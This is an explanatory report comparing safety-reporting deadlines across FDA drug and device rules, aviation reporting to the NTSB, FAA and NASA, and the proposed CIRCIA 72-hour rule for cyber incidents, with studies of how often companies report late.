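In a blinded trial, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is taking the drug and who is taking a placebo. To report a suspected reaction, the sponsor has to find out what the patient was taking, which can weaken the trial. Marketed drugs don't raise this problem. The FDA told sponsors to unblind only the patient concerned, and to consult the agency first if even that would compromise the study. The risk to the study matters most when the trial counts deaths to see whether the drug works.

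The device rule covers more near misses than the drug rule. Manufacturers must report malfunctions as well as injuries, so they may have to report an infusion pump that stops when nobody is attached to it. Malfunctions made up 65% of the device reports the FDA received between September 2019 and December 2022, based on counts in BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*.

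### How the FDA arrived at 15 days

The number 15 is older than the present rule. By the early 1980s companies had 15 working days to report any unexpected experience, serious or not. The FDA described that limit in the preamble to its *New Drug and Antibiotic Regulations* of February 1985, but did not explain the original choice of 15.

The FDA had first proposed to drop the 15-day deadline for most cases. Companies would have had 30 working days to report almost every adverse experience, and 15 only for deaths and life-threatening reactions missing from the label. Commenters objected that this would bury the important cases among trivial, familiar ones. The FDA was receiving almost 40,000 reports a year and had few staff to read them. It dropped the plan and created the present division between serious, unexpected experiences and everything else. It also decided to require quarterly reports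 for the first three years, because the worst problems with a new drug usually appear in that time.

Other commenters wanted deaths reported immediately, within 24 hours, or within a week. The FDA answered that a shorter limit would mainly produce more incomplete reports, which would "clog up the system with useless information". In its experience, 15 working days gave companies enough time to gather the facts for a meaningful first report. This is a reason not to set a much shorter limit, but it would support 12 or 18 days about as well.

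The 1985 rule also required a 15-day report when a known serious reaction became significantly more frequent. No single case could show such an increase, so the 15 days began when the company determined that the frequency had risen. The FDA abolished this requirement in June 1997. Today, if a listed and sometimes fatal reaction becomes twice as common, the company does not have to report the increase within 15 days, and the FDA must find it in the periodic reports or in its own database.

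The change from working to calendar days came from the International Conference on Harmonisation (ICH), an effort to align the technical requirements for medicines in the European Union, Japan and the United States. Its guideline E2A, which the FDA published as *Clinical Safety Data Management* (1995), covered reports from clinical trials and set limits of seven and 15 calendar days. The FDA adopted these limits for trials, then also applied the 15-day limit to marketed drugs, although the guideline did not cover them.

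The effects ran in opposite directions:

- Marketed drugs went from 15 working days, about three weeks, to 15 calendar days.
- Written reports from trials went from ten working days, about two weeks, to 15 calendar days.
- Telephone reports of deaths and life-threatening reactions in trials went from three working days to seven calendar days.

Harmonisation therefore shortened the reporting time for marketed drugs by nearly a third and lengthened both limits for trials, where the patients may be at greater risk. Twelve commenters called the new limit for marketed drugs overly burdensome. International companies said they needed time to receive and translate foreign reports, and one commenter predicted that many reports would be incomplete. Several asked for 20 to 22 calendar days, which is about as long as the old limit.

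The FDA refused because it wanted the same limit before and after approval, and wanted all periods counted in calendar days to prevent misunderstandings. It also said that 15 calendar days were enough to gather and interpret the data. In 1985 it had said the same of 21 calendar days and warned that less time would lead to incomplete reports. The 1997 rule gives no data showing that anything had changed, and no medical reason for preferring 15 days to 20.

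After objections, the agency did extend the proposed deadline for distributors to pass reports to the company that holds a drug's approval, from three calendar days to five. The new periods took effect on 6 April 1998. The 15-day limit for marketed drugs was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in July 2026. The FDA had last amended that section in 2014, when it made electronic reports compulsory.

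Harmonisation influenced the definitions as much as it influenced the deadline. In 1985 a reaction counted as serious if it required treatment with a prescription drug, so a rash treated with prescription steroid cream could qualify. In 1994 the FDA proposed a new test that included any medical or surgical treatment to prevent permanent damage. Twenty-five commenters opposed it, many because it differed from the international definition, and the agency adopted the ICH's wording almost exactly. A company that sells a drug in Japan, France and the United States can now apply nearly the same test to cases from all three countries.

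### Late reports about drugs

Nobody published a measurement of how well companies met the deadline until 17 years after the change, when Paul Ma, Iván Marinovic and Pinar Karaca-Mandic did so in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in July 2015. For the more than 1.6 million initial reports that the FDA had classed as expedited between January 2004 and June 2014, they counted the days between the company receiving the information and the FDA receiving the report. They found that 160,383 reports, or 9.94%, were late, according to Medical Xpress' *Some adverse drug events not reported by manufacturers to FDA* (2015).

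Nearly half of the late reports took more than three months. According to Psychiatric News' *1 in 10 Serious or Unexpected Adverse Drug Events Not Reported* (2015), 5.2% of all reports took 16 to 90 days, 2.2% took 91 to 180 days, and 2.5% took longer. The first group includes reports from one day to more than ten weeks late, so the figures don't show how often companies narrowly missed the deadline.

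Reports of deaths were less likely to arrive on time than other reports (about 88% compared with 91%), according to Reuters Health. Deaths made up roughly a fifth of all expedited reports but a quarter of the late ones. Death reports were also more likely to take more than 90 days (almost 6% compared with 4%), according to Andrews (2015) in *Are Big Drug Companies Too Slow to Report Patient Deaths*.

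MDedge's *Drug manufacturers delayed reporting serious unexpected adverse events* reports that the link with death remained after Ma and colleagues adjusted for the patient's age, sex and weight, other prescriptions, who had reported the event to the company, and whether the report was electronic or on paper. Without these adjustments, differences between the cases could have accounted for some of the link. Patients who die may be older, for example, or take more drugs at once, which makes a report harder to prepare.

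Companies may be checking reports of deaths more carefully. Kenneth Getz of Tufts University, who took no part in the study, told Reuters Health that verification takes a lot of work and that speed should not come before accuracy. Karaca-Mandic (2015), in *Some Adverse Events Not Reported in Regulated Time Frame To FDA*, accepted that more careful checking might explain the delays. Deaths can be hard to investigate because the patient cannot answer questions and the family may be slow to release records.

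But the rule gives companies no extra time for checking. They are supposed to report what they have heard, without deciding whether it is accurate or whether the drug was responsible, and to send further information in a follow-up report. Verification could plausibly delay a report from 15 days to 25, but it is a poor explanation for a first report that takes more than six months.

The less innocent explanation is that companies delay bad news about their products. The dates alone can't show whether this is true, because they don't record motives. Marinovic told Andrews that either the rules were unreasonable or the FDA's enforcement was weak. Karaca-Mandic acknowledged that the study didn't test whether 15 days was the right limit.

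The true rate of lateness was probably higher than 9.94%, because the companies supplied the dates and classified the cases. A company can escape the deadline by recording a later date of receipt or by downgrading a case so that it is no longer "serious". Downgraded cases would not have appeared in the study. The FDA has sent companies warning letters about both practices, according to Andrews, but nobody knows how common they are.

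Penalties for late reports were hard to find. The FDA can withdraw its approval of a drug if the company fails to report, but that would also take the drug away from patients who need it, so companies have little reason to fear it. According to *Drug manufacturers delay reporting serious adverse events* in The Pharmaceutical Journal, Rita Redberg, the editor of *JAMA Internal Medicine*, wrote that the agency had taken no disciplinary action against late filers. Concealment can be far more expensive. GlaxoSmithKline paid $3 billion to settle federal charges over several drugs, including one that it had withheld safety data about the diabetes drug Avandia.

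### Late reports about devices

Karaca-Mandic and Redberg later joined a similar study of medical devices. Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues (2025), in *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers*, examined 4,432,548 initial reports that manufacturers sent to the FDA between 1 September 2019 and 31 December 2022. They compared the date on which each manufacturer said it had learned of the event with the date on which the FDA received the report. BMJ Group gives these counts:

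| Time from the manufacturer's notice to the FDA's receipt | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 days (on time) | 3,146,957 | 71.0% |
| 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| More than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Missing or invalid dates | 685,094 | 15.5% |

The overall rate of late reporting is uncertain because of the reports in the last row. Some had no usable date, and others had dates that implied the FDA had heard of the event before the manufacturer did. In all, 600,497 reports are known to have been late, which is 13.5% of the total and 16% of those with usable dates. If every report in the last row was also late, the overall rate would be 29%. BMJ Group announced that over 1.2 million reports had missed the deadline, which is possible only if nearly nine in ten of the reports in the last row were late.

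About two-thirds of the reports known to be late took more than six months. Three of the 3,028 manufacturers in the study accounted for 54.8% of all late reports: Becton Dickinson with 25.2%, Medtronic with 19.5% and Dentsply with 10.1% (Schneider 2025, *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data*). Most manufacturers therefore did better than the industry's average rate suggests, and a few did far worse.

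Becton Dickinson disputed what its share meant. After an FDA inspection in March 2020, the company reviewed 2 million service records dating from 2018 and reported the events it found. Its spokesman, Troy Kirkpatrick, told MedTech Dive that these were not delayed reports of customers' complaints and that the company had since improved its computer and quality systems.

If that is right, the fault lay in detection or determination, because the evidence was in the company's files and nobody had recognised it as reportable. The FDA still learned of the events months or years afterwards. The reply shows how far timeliness depends on the date a company counts from. A manufacturer that finds an old event in its records will appear very late if it counts from the original service visit, but punctual if it counts from the day of the search. Becton Dickinson's records cannot explain the whole result,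 because about 449,000 late reports would remain without them, some 10% of all the reports in the study.

Other late reports also came in batches. A single model of glucose monitor accounted for 7% of them. Its manufacturer had filed reports steadily and on time for years, then filed all the late ones in the month it recalled the device. An FDA analyst watching the punctual reports would have had no sign that anything was missing. Everhart told Schneider that with spikes like these the agency "can't really stop it until after it happens".

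Reports of deaths were late less often than reports of other device events, the reverse of the pattern for drugs. On the published counts, 7.4% of death reports were known to be late, compared with 12.8% for injuries and 14.0% for malfunctions. Device manufacturers may give deaths priority, but misclassification may also explain the difference, because manufacturers often record deaths as injuries or malfunctions. Among reports with usable dates, 22.4% were late for the highest-risk devices and 6.9% for the lowest-risk devices, so manufacturers did not generally give priority to dangerous cases.

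Compliance with the five-day limit is unknown. According to MedTech Dive, the FDA's database does not mark which events were subject to it, so a report that arrived on day 28 counts as on time even if it was due in the first week.

Everhart and colleagues recommended warning letters followed by real penalties, and a public list of the manufacturers and devices with the most late reports. Late reporting is so concentrated that bringing three companies up to standard would eliminate more than half of the known late reports.

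### Missing reports and useless ones

Neither study could count the events that companies never heard about. Manufacturers and regulators learn of most side effects and device failures only if a busy doctor or patient chooses to report them. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* found that about 45% of health professionals had come across an adverse event involving a device, but only about 17% had ever reported one. The results varied greatly between surveys, with a likely range of 12% to 24% for the second figure. Someone who saw ten failures and reported one counts among the 17%, so the share of events that reach a manufacturer or regulator is probably lower than the two percentages suggest.

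Ma and colleagues suggested that doctors and patients should report directly to the FDA, which would remove the company's delay. Ma told Andrews that only about 30,000 of the 640,000 reports in 2013 had come to the agency this way. Companies would still have to submit any follow-up information they obtained on reports the FDA forwarded to them, though they would not have to send back the reports themselves. Direct reporting would also not solve the problem of doctors who don't report at all.

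In clinical trials the FDA has had the opposite problem, an excess of uninformative reports. Under the 1997 rule, a sponsor had to report a serious, unexpected event if it could not rule out the drug as the cause. Events easily met this standard in cancer trials, where many patients fall gravely ill from the disease itself. The sponsor also had to report every further case until it updated its investigator brochure, which summarizes what is known about the drug for trial doctors. Each report went to all of these doctors, so a doctor in a large trial could receive a stream of single cases with no indication of whether the drug had caused any of them.

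The FDA revised these requirements in *Investigational New Drug Safety Reporting Requirements for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2010). Six years later, its officials still found most of the expedited trial reports uninformative (Mezher, 2016, *Drug Safety Reports Still Uninformative, FDA Officials Say*). Sponsors have good reason to report doubtful cases, because reporting too much takes some staff time, while leaving out a real reaction may lead to questions from the FDA after another patient has died.

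Everhart and colleagues proposed a way to find harm from medical devices without waiting for anyone to report it. Hospitals and insurers would record each device's unique identifier in health records and insurance claims, and researchers could then compare how patients with different models fared. For example, they could see whether people with one type of implant had an unusual number of repeat operations. The method would work less well for a pump that stopped without harming anyone, because the patient's records might not show the failure.

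## Aviation: separate clocks for accidents, defects and voluntary reports

Drug and device companies all report to the FDA, but aviation reports are divided among three federal agencies, so one event can trigger several deadlines. Suppose a turbine blade breaks on an airliner just after take-off and pieces burst through the engine casing. The captain shuts the engine down, strays above the assigned altitude, and returns to the airport. The airline must notify the NTSB immediately and send the FAA a report on the engine within about four days. The air traffic controller must report the emergency before the end of the shift. The captain has ten days to report the altitude error to the National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA), and may avoid a suspension by doing so.

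| Who reports | To whom | What | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft operator | NTSB | Accident or listed serious incident | Immediately; written report within 10 days of an accident |
| Manufacturer | FAA | Defect linked to a listed danger | 24 hours after determining that it has occurred |
| Airline | FAA office in Oklahoma City | Listed failure or defect in an aircraft | 96 hours after the end of the reporting day |
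| Airline | FAA | Other mechanical interruptions to flights | Tenth day of the following month |
| Air traffic controller | Supervisor, who enters it in an FAA database | Suspected unsafe occurrence on a fixed list | End of the shift |
| Pilot, mechanic or anyone else | NASA | Any aviation safety problem (voluntary) | 10 days, to qualify for protection from penalty |

### Immediate notice of accidents

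The NTSB's rule, Part 830, requires the operator to notify the nearest NTSB office "immediately, and by the most expeditious means available" (eCFR, *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft*). It sets no limit in hours for this first notice, so anyone using the NTSB's files to measure timeliness must first choose a cut-off.

An accident is an event in which someone dies or is seriously injured, or the aircraft is substantially damaged, after the first person boards intending to fly and before the last one leaves. Damage confined to one engine does not count as substantial, so the burst engine is a serious incident unless the pieces also hurt someone or tear into the wing. For an incident, unlike an accident, the operator writes the later report only if the NTSB asks for one.

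Even a rule this simple can leave an operator unsure whether the clock has started. An injury is serious if, for example, it breaks a major bone or damages an internal organ, and doctors may recognise that within hours. It is also serious if it leads to a hospital stay of more than 48 hours that begins within seven days of the injury. If turbulence throws a flight attendant against the ceiling and she is hospitalised with bad bruising, the airline may not know until the third day of her stay that it has had an accident.

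The NTSB wants prompt notice mainly because evidence disappears. In January 2010, NTSB's *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft* (2010) added several kinds of incident to the list of events that must be reported to it, including engine failures in which debris escapes through the casing. According to a law firm's summary, Holland & Knight's *NTSB Amends Reporting Requirements* (2010), late notice of such failures had already cost investigators critical evidence. Airlines were already reporting engine failures to the FAA, but only an event on the NTSB's list triggers the duty to preserve evidence, so an airline could have met the FAA's deadline while a repair shop was taking the engine apart.

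### Defects found by manufacturers and airlines

Manufacturers have the shortest numerical deadline in aviation and the most control over when it begins, because the 24 hours in section 21.3 of Title 14 start when they decide that an event is reportable. Under FAA's *Design Approval Holder Reporting Requirements*, a company should collect, monitor and investigate safety events, decide whether they are reportable, and then report them, and the 24 hours apply only to the last step.

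The trigger is also narrower than "serious defect". In a training sheet, the Aeronautical Repair Station Association (ARSA, 2023) warns that manufacturers must report a defect only if they determine that it has resulted in a listed occurrence. The list includes the complete loss of more than one electrical or hydraulic system, and the failure of more than one airspeed, altitude or attitude instrument on the same flight. A leak of flammable fluid counts only in an area where something could ignite it. A separate paragraph of section 21.3 covers a defect in a part that has left the factory, if the manufacturer determines that the defect could cause a listed occurrence.

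According to another ARSA sheet, to avoid duplicate reports, a manufacturer need not report a failure that someone else has already reported to the FAA, or that an operator has reported to the NTSB as an accident. Failures caused by improper maintenance or use are also exempt. When the FAA created this reporting duty in 1970, some commenters preferred closer liaison with manufacturers, but the FAA replied that liaison could not replace a rule.

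Airlines have less discretion over most of what they report. The eCFR's *Records and Reports* lists 17 kinds of failure, malfunction or defect that an airline must report when it occurs or when staff detect it. They include fires and false fire warnings in flight, engine shutdowns, unwanted movements of the landing gear, emergency exits that do not work, and cracks or corrosion beyond the permitted maximum. An airline must also report anything else that "in its opinion" has endangered or may endanger an aircraft. The first report names the part, gives the apparent cause of the problem, and states whether the airline grounded the aircraft. The airline must send later information in a supplement "expeditiously", with no numerical deadline. Less serious mechanical problems that interrupt a flight go into a monthly summary.

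### Why 72 hours became 96

Airlines once had 72 hours to file a service difficulty report. Extending the deadline to 96 hours took more than five years and began with worries about old aircraft. On 28 April 1988, part of the fuselage of an ageing Boeing 737 tore open in flight. The FAA and the industry then set up a joint effort on ageing airliners, which also examined how airlines, manufacturers and the agency told one another about defects.

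The FAA's *Operational and Structural Difficulty Reports* (1995), the proposal that followed, describes how slowly airlines' reports circulated. A local FAA inspector reviewed each report and mailed it to Oklahoma City, where staff typed it into a database. The FAA then sent a weekly summary to manufacturers, airlines and repair stations. Airlines complained that warnings reached them late. The FAA proposed electronic filing, which would make a report available on the next business day.

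The FAA adopted a longer list of reportable defects and a 96-hour deadline in September 2000. In *Service Difficulty Reports* (2000), it reasoned that another day would let airlines file fewer incomplete reports. American Airlines and the airlines' trade association objected more to when the clock started than to the length of the deadline. They wanted it to start when an aircraft returned to service, because mechanics often find cracks during overhauls that last for weeks. Southwest Airlines predicted many "open" reports on unfinished repairs. The FAA replied that the deadline had always run from discovery, and that even an incomplete report might be the first sign of a problem in other airlines' aircraft.

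Delta instead objected that repeated reports of a defect with a known repair add nothing. The FAA disagreed because it would not know how often defects occurred if airlines stopped reporting the ones they could fix. Delta treated the reports as warnings, while the FAA also wanted to use them to find patterns.

The 2000 rule never took effect. Airlines estimated far higher costs than the FAA had, largely because they expected to file many more reports, and the agency postponed the rule four times. The FAA's final rule of December 2005 withdrew it but kept some of the least controversial parts, including the 96-hour deadline, which took effect on 30 January 2006. The FAA estimated that the package would save airlines and other operators between $16.13 million and $38.96 million over ten years, but the published summary includes no estimate of the cost of receiving warnings a day later.

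The 2005 rule may still have made some warnings arrive sooner, because it told airlines to send reports straight to Oklahoma City. The local inspector would then read them in the database instead of holding them up. Saving several days of posting and waiting would more than make up for the extra day. One commenter doubted that the computer system was ready. Electronic filing had left him with a severe backlog, and after he went back to paper, his weekly work on the reports fell from eight hours to about one. The FAA acknowledged that the system had technical problems before 2004 but said new instructions had fixed most of them.

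The FAA later gave airlines much of what they had asked for on when the reporting clock starts. ARSA reported that in February 2012 the FAA issued guidance for aircraft out of service for more than 72 hours. Under that guidance, an airline meets the rule if it reports the repairs within 96 hours after the aircraft is approved to fly again. Suppose an aircraft enters the hangar on 1 March for 30 days, and a mechanic finds a cracked frame on the morning of 3 March. The report would be due around 8 March if the clock started at discovery, but under the guidance it is due around 4 April. The grounded aircraft endangers nobody meanwhile, but other aircraft of the same age and type may be flying with the same crack.

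### Controllers report before they go home

The FAA runs most air traffic control in the United States, so a controller's report goes to the controller's own employer. FAA's *Air Traffic Organization (ATO) Occurrence Reporting* (2022) requires controllers to report each suspected occurrence on a fixed list as soon as practical, and no later than the end of the shift. The list includes aircraft that come too close together, aircraft that stray from their assigned altitude or route, and in-flight emergencies. The supervisor must also enter the report in the database before the end of the current shift. Reports about flights over the ocean, and those that begin with an inquiry, can be reviewed locally for up to five working days before they go to the quality assurance staff.

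The deadline suits controllers' work because they see most of these events on their screens within seconds and must report anything they suspect, without first establishing what happened. They also remember the exchange best on the same day. Requiring reports on suspicion will produce false alarms and duplicates. The FAA accepts this and encourages everyone who knows of an event to report it, because it prefers several reports of one event to none.

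Two other features encourage reporting. First, a report should not automatically lead to corrective action, and managers may not mention the occurrence in an employee's training record. Second, an automated FAA system picks out risky air traffic operations for staff to review. If staff find an unreported event that required a report, they create the report themselves and notify the control tower or centre. The FAA could use these independent findings to estimate what share of reportable events get reported, at least among events that appear in its data.

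### Ten days to write to NASA

*NASA ASRS Reports*, published by the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), traces the voluntary system to a lack of information sharing revealed by a crash investigation. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same high ground. United had warned its own pilots, but pilots at other airlines had not heard about the problem.

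The FAA opened a voluntary reporting programme on 30 April 1975. Less than four months later it handed the reports to NASA, which does not license pilots or punish them. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explains that this arrangement protects the reporter's anonymity and so increases the flow of information.

Pilots, controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and anyone else may file reports with NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA stamps the date on the strip of the form that has the reporter's name, returns the strip as a receipt and normally keeps no copy. It then removes details that could identify the people involved. If a problem needs urgent attention, NASA promptly sends the anonymous version to the FAA. The FAA may not use a report, or anything derived from it, to punish anyone unless the report concerns a crime or an accident. NASA passes reports of crimes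 and accidents to the authorities with the reporter's name attached.

Filing does not prevent the FAA from acting on evidence from another source. In the example at the start of this section, the controller may already have reported the captain's altitude. The FAA can still find that she broke the rules, and the finding can go on her record. But it will not fine her or suspend her licence if she meets four conditions:

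1. The violation was inadvertent.
2. It did not involve a crime or an accident, or reveal a lack of qualification or competence.
3. The FAA had not found her in violation in the previous five years.
4. She can prove that she sent NASA a written report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when she knew or should have known of it.

The phrase "should have known" sets a limit that the manufacturers' rule lacks. The FAA adopted this starting point in December 2011. Talbot Martin, who advises pilots on enforcement cases, tells them to file even if they learn of a possible problem more than ten days after the flight. A captain who first hears of the altitude error from an FAA letter three weeks later may still qualify, but a captain who saw the altimeter at the time and ignored it cannot count the ten days from the letter.

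### A deadline tied to a benefit

When a regulator enforces a deadline with a penalty, it has to find the firms that failed to report. A firm that misses the deadline by a day may decide it is safer not to report at all, or may record a later date of discovery. NASA's ten-day deadline puts the burden on the pilot, who must produce the stamped receipt to claim protection. The FAA does not have to search for pilots who failed to file, because they have broken no reporting rule and have only lost that protection.

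Pilots have a strong incentive to file when someone else may have seen the mistake. AOPA notes that they often file to obtain the waiver. A pilot who has just heard a controller question her altitude has good reason to file that evening, but she would have much less to gain if nobody had noticed. The number of reports therefore depends partly on how likely pilots think they are to be caught, and does not measure how often mistakes happen. Timeliness would also be an almost meaningless measure, because a pilot who has missed the ten-day deadline has little reason to file at all.

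The FAA gives up little by offering this benefit because it keeps its power over the worst cases. The waiver does not cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, and a report to NASA does not replace any compulsory report. Legal scholars have questioned how much the protection contributes to reporting. In the subtitle of *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, Eisenbraun asked whether immunity was "the vital provision". Anonymity and the wish to prevent the next accident could also explain why people report, and the three influences are hard to separate because they occur together.

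The FAA offers companies a similar bargain. An airline that promptly discloses its own violation, stops it and corrects the cause can avoid a fine. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had flown 46 aircraft without required inspections for fuselage cracks, then went on flying some of them for about a week. An FAA inspector should have checked that the violation had stopped. The Department of Transportation's Inspector General found in 2008 that the inspector had accepted the disclosure even though the aircraft were still flying. The FAA later proposed a fine of $10.2 million.

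European law requires aviation staff to report and protects them when they do. Under Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015, pilots, engineers, controllers and other listed staff have 72 hours after becoming aware of a reportable occurrence to tell their organisation or the authority. An organisation then has 72 hours after it becomes aware to tell the authority, so a report can lawfully take six days to get there. If the organisation identifies a safety risk, it must give the authority preliminary results within 30 days and, in principle, final results within three months. Governments generally may not prosecute unintentional breaches that they learn of only through these reports, and employers may not punish staff for them. Neither protection covers wilful misconduct or severe disregard of an obvious risk. Failing to report is illegal for a European pilot, while an American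 pilot who doesn't report usually only loses the waiver.

### What reviews have found about compliance

Official reviews of service difficulty reports have focused on the reports' quality, and there appears to be no recent published figure for how many are late. In March 1991 the General Accounting Office, Congress's audit body, called for changes to the programme. The FAA proposed changes in 1995, partly in response, and acknowledged that airlines interpreted the rules differently, so their reports were inconsistent and the data incomplete. In 2000 it conceded that subjective reporting triggers could lead analysts to find false trends.

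These faults make it hard to judge from the totals how complete the reporting is. If one airline reports twice as many cracks per aircraft as another, its fleet may be in worse condition, or its mechanics may report more of what they find. When the FAA withdrew the 2000 rule, it accepted that a longer list of triggers could fill the database with inappropriate data and make real dangers harder to identify.

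### How many bird strikes go unreported

Collisions with birds and other wildlife are one of the few areas of aviation in which anyone has estimated the share of events that get reported. Wei and Heim cite an estimate by Richard Dolbeer, a wildlife expert, that 91% of strikes involving commercial aircraft are reported. Most strikes cause no damage, and reporting them is voluntary, so the high reporting rate did not depend on a deadline.

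An estimate of this kind needs a second list of strikes that someone compiled for another purpose, such as an airline's maintenance log. Suppose the log contains 200 strikes and the FAA's database contains 182 of them. The FAA has 182 of the 200 known strikes, or 91%. If the database holds 455 strikes for that airline in all, the estimated true total is:

**455 × 200 ÷ 182 = 500 strikes**

The calculation assumes that appearing on one list doesn't make a strike more likely to appear on the other, which is often false. A mechanic who finds blood and feathers in an engine will probably both log the strike and report it, while a strike by a small bird that leaves no mark appears on neither list. The overlap then makes reporting look more complete than it is.

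Avionics Today's *FAA Wildlife Strike Report Sees Increased Reporting* (2015), which covers Dolbeer's 2015 report for the FAA, gives a much lower figure. It says 47% of strikes between 2009 and 2013 reached the FAA's wildlife database, up from 42% between 2004 and 2008. This figure appears to cover private as well as commercial flying. Both estimates could be right if, for example, commercial aircraft had half of all strikes and other aircraft reported only 3% of theirs. The 91% may also apply to a narrower group of strikes than all commercial ones. Until that is clear, it is safer to treat 91% as the upper end of what voluntary reporting has achieved.

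Reported wildlife strikes rose from 1,851 in 1990 to 11,399 in 2013, according to AIN's *Wildlife Strike Reports Continue to Increase*. Reports of strikes that damaged the aircraft rose much less, from 340 to 605, with a peak of 764 in 2000. Their share of all reports fell from 18% to 5%. More birds and more flights would tend to increase both damaging and non-damaging strikes, so much of the difference probably comes from people reporting minor strikes that they once ignored.

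Dolbeer concluded that the FAA did not need to make reporting compulsory, because it already received enough reports to follow national trends. That test is reasonable here, since an airport deciding whether to drain a pond needs to know which birds cause trouble, and reports of half the strikes may be enough to show that. An earlier study, *Trends in Wildlife Strike Reporting*, treats the species as the most critical item in a report. Without it, a thousand reports that list only "bird" would be of little help to the airport, even if they were complete by the usual measure.

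### Boeing and the missing alert

Two vanes on the nose of a Boeing 737 MAX measure its angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If their readings differ by more than 10 degrees for 10 seconds, the pilots should see "AOA DISAGREE" on their displays. Boeing intended the alert to be standard on every MAX, but it did not work on most of them.

Boeing gave its account in a statement on 5 May 2019. It had begun delivering the aircraft in May 2017, and within several months its engineers found that the display software switched on the alert only if the airline had bought an optional angle-of-attack indicator. Company experts reviewed the fault, decided that it did not adversely affect safety or operation, and left the fix for the next planned software update. Leaders of the House transportation committee later said Boeing had scheduled that update for 2020. Boeing said its senior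 leaders did not know of the fault at the time.

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. False readings from one of its vanes had led an automatic system to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing told the FAA about the alert only after this crash. In December 2018 a Boeing safety board reviewed the question again and reached the same conclusion. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after another false vane reading, killing 157 people. Two months later Daniel Elwell, the FAA's acting head, told a House hearing that he was unhappy about the 13 months between Boeing's discovery and its disclosure.

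Indonesian investigators listed the missing alert among the factors that contributed to the Lion Air crash. They found that it mattered to mechanics as well as pilots. The same vane had misread on the previous day's flight, but without the alert the crew could not record the disagreement, and the mechanics lost a clue that could have led them to the faulty vane. Boeing had defended its decision on the grounds that pilots fly by airspeed, altitude and attitude, and it regarded the alert as supplementary information. An FAA review board also rated the fault as low risk, although the agency said that earlier notice to airlines could have reduced confusion.

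The manufacturers' 24-hour deadline had no effect here because a non-working alert is not on the list of reportable occurrences, and Boeing had not determined that it could cause one. A one-hour deadline would have had no effect either. A limit on evaluation time, like the one the NRC's Part 21 sets for nuclear suppliers, would not have helped, because Boeing finished its evaluation and decided that the fault was not a safety matter.

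A trigger that did not depend on this judgement would have worked better. If manufacturers had been required to report any standard cockpit warning that did not work as the manual described, the FAA and the airlines could have learned of the fault in 2017. Such a rule would bring in some trivial faults, but it would be far narrower than a duty to report every software discrepancy in an airliner. Pilots would also know which warnings in their manuals they could not rely on.

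## Critical infrastructure: the 72-hour cyber incident rule

CIRCIA became law on 15 March 2022. Once its final rule takes effect, it will apply the same deadlines to 16 sectors of the economy, including energy, health care, banking, transport and information technology. It will cover hundreds of thousands of organisations, compared with a few dozen power plants under the NRC's telephone rule.

Companies already had many cyber reporting rules to follow. CISA's *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024), the agency's proposal for carrying out the Act, counted more than three dozen federal requirements, and every state has a law on data breaches. Most of the federal rules applied to a single industry or kind of business, and no agency had the job of combining the reports. The lack of combined reports mattered in 2020, when hackers hid malicious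 code in an update to SolarWinds software and reached customers in many industries at once. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, told senators the following February that "the more dots you have, the more likely you are to see a pattern".

### What makes an incident substantial

Companies must report only "substantial" incidents. Congress set minimum conditions for these and left the full definition to CISA. Under the proposal, an incident is substantial if it leads to any of four results:

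- a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, meaning that someone sees, alters or blocks access to information or systems without permission
- a serious impact on the safety and resilience of the company's operations
- a disruption of its ability to do business or deliver goods and services
- unauthorised access gained through a supplier, such as a cloud provider, or through a tampered product

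The supplier trigger applies however small the harm. A company must report an intrusion through a hacked software update even if it has no sign that the intruder took anything. If the intruder gets in through a flaw in the company's own code, the company must report only if one of the other three results follows. CISA reasoned that an attack on one supplier can do national damage even when each customer suffers little.

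The proposal gives examples, including these:

| Probably reportable | Probably not reportable |
|---|---|
| An attack keeps customers from using a service for an extended period | A website with no critical function goes down briefly |
| Ransomware locks a company out of its industrial controls | Antivirus software quarantines a malicious program before it runs |
| An intruder enters with a password stolen from a service provider | A thief gets one employee's password, but a second login check keeps the thief out |

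All the examples in the right-hand column are near misses or minor disruptions. A government council on incident reporting helped develop a broader model definition that included incidents still under investigation that "could reasonably lead to" harm. CISA left those words out because the Act requires the harm to have occurred. So if a firewall stops an attack on a water plant's chlorine controls, the plant has no duty to report it, even though the same attacker may succeed at the next plant.

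The definition also excludes authorised security tests that go wrong, lawful government activity such as a search under a warrant, and threats of disruption that the attacker never carries out. But a company that pays because of such a threat must still report the payment.

### One utility through all three duties

Suppose the proposed rule is in force. At 6 a.m. on a Saturday, operators at a water utility serving 200,000 people find that the screen controlling chlorine doses has frozen. They switch to manual control and suspect a failed software update. At 10 a.m. an engineer finds encrypted files and a ransom note. The utility now reasonably believes that a substantial incident has occurred, so its report is due by 10 a.m. on Tuesday.

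The four hours of checking do not count toward the 72 hours. CISA accepts that a company may need preliminary analysis to rule out harmless causes, but expects this to take "hours, not days" and to involve technical experts rather than senior executives. The utility could not delay the start by waiting for its board to meet on Monday. If the ransom note had been on the screen at 6 a.m., the 72 hours would probably have started then.

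The utility files its report on Monday afternoon, describing the affected systems, the estimated dates of the attack and the effect on its operations. It does not know how the attackers got in, so it enters "unknown at this time".

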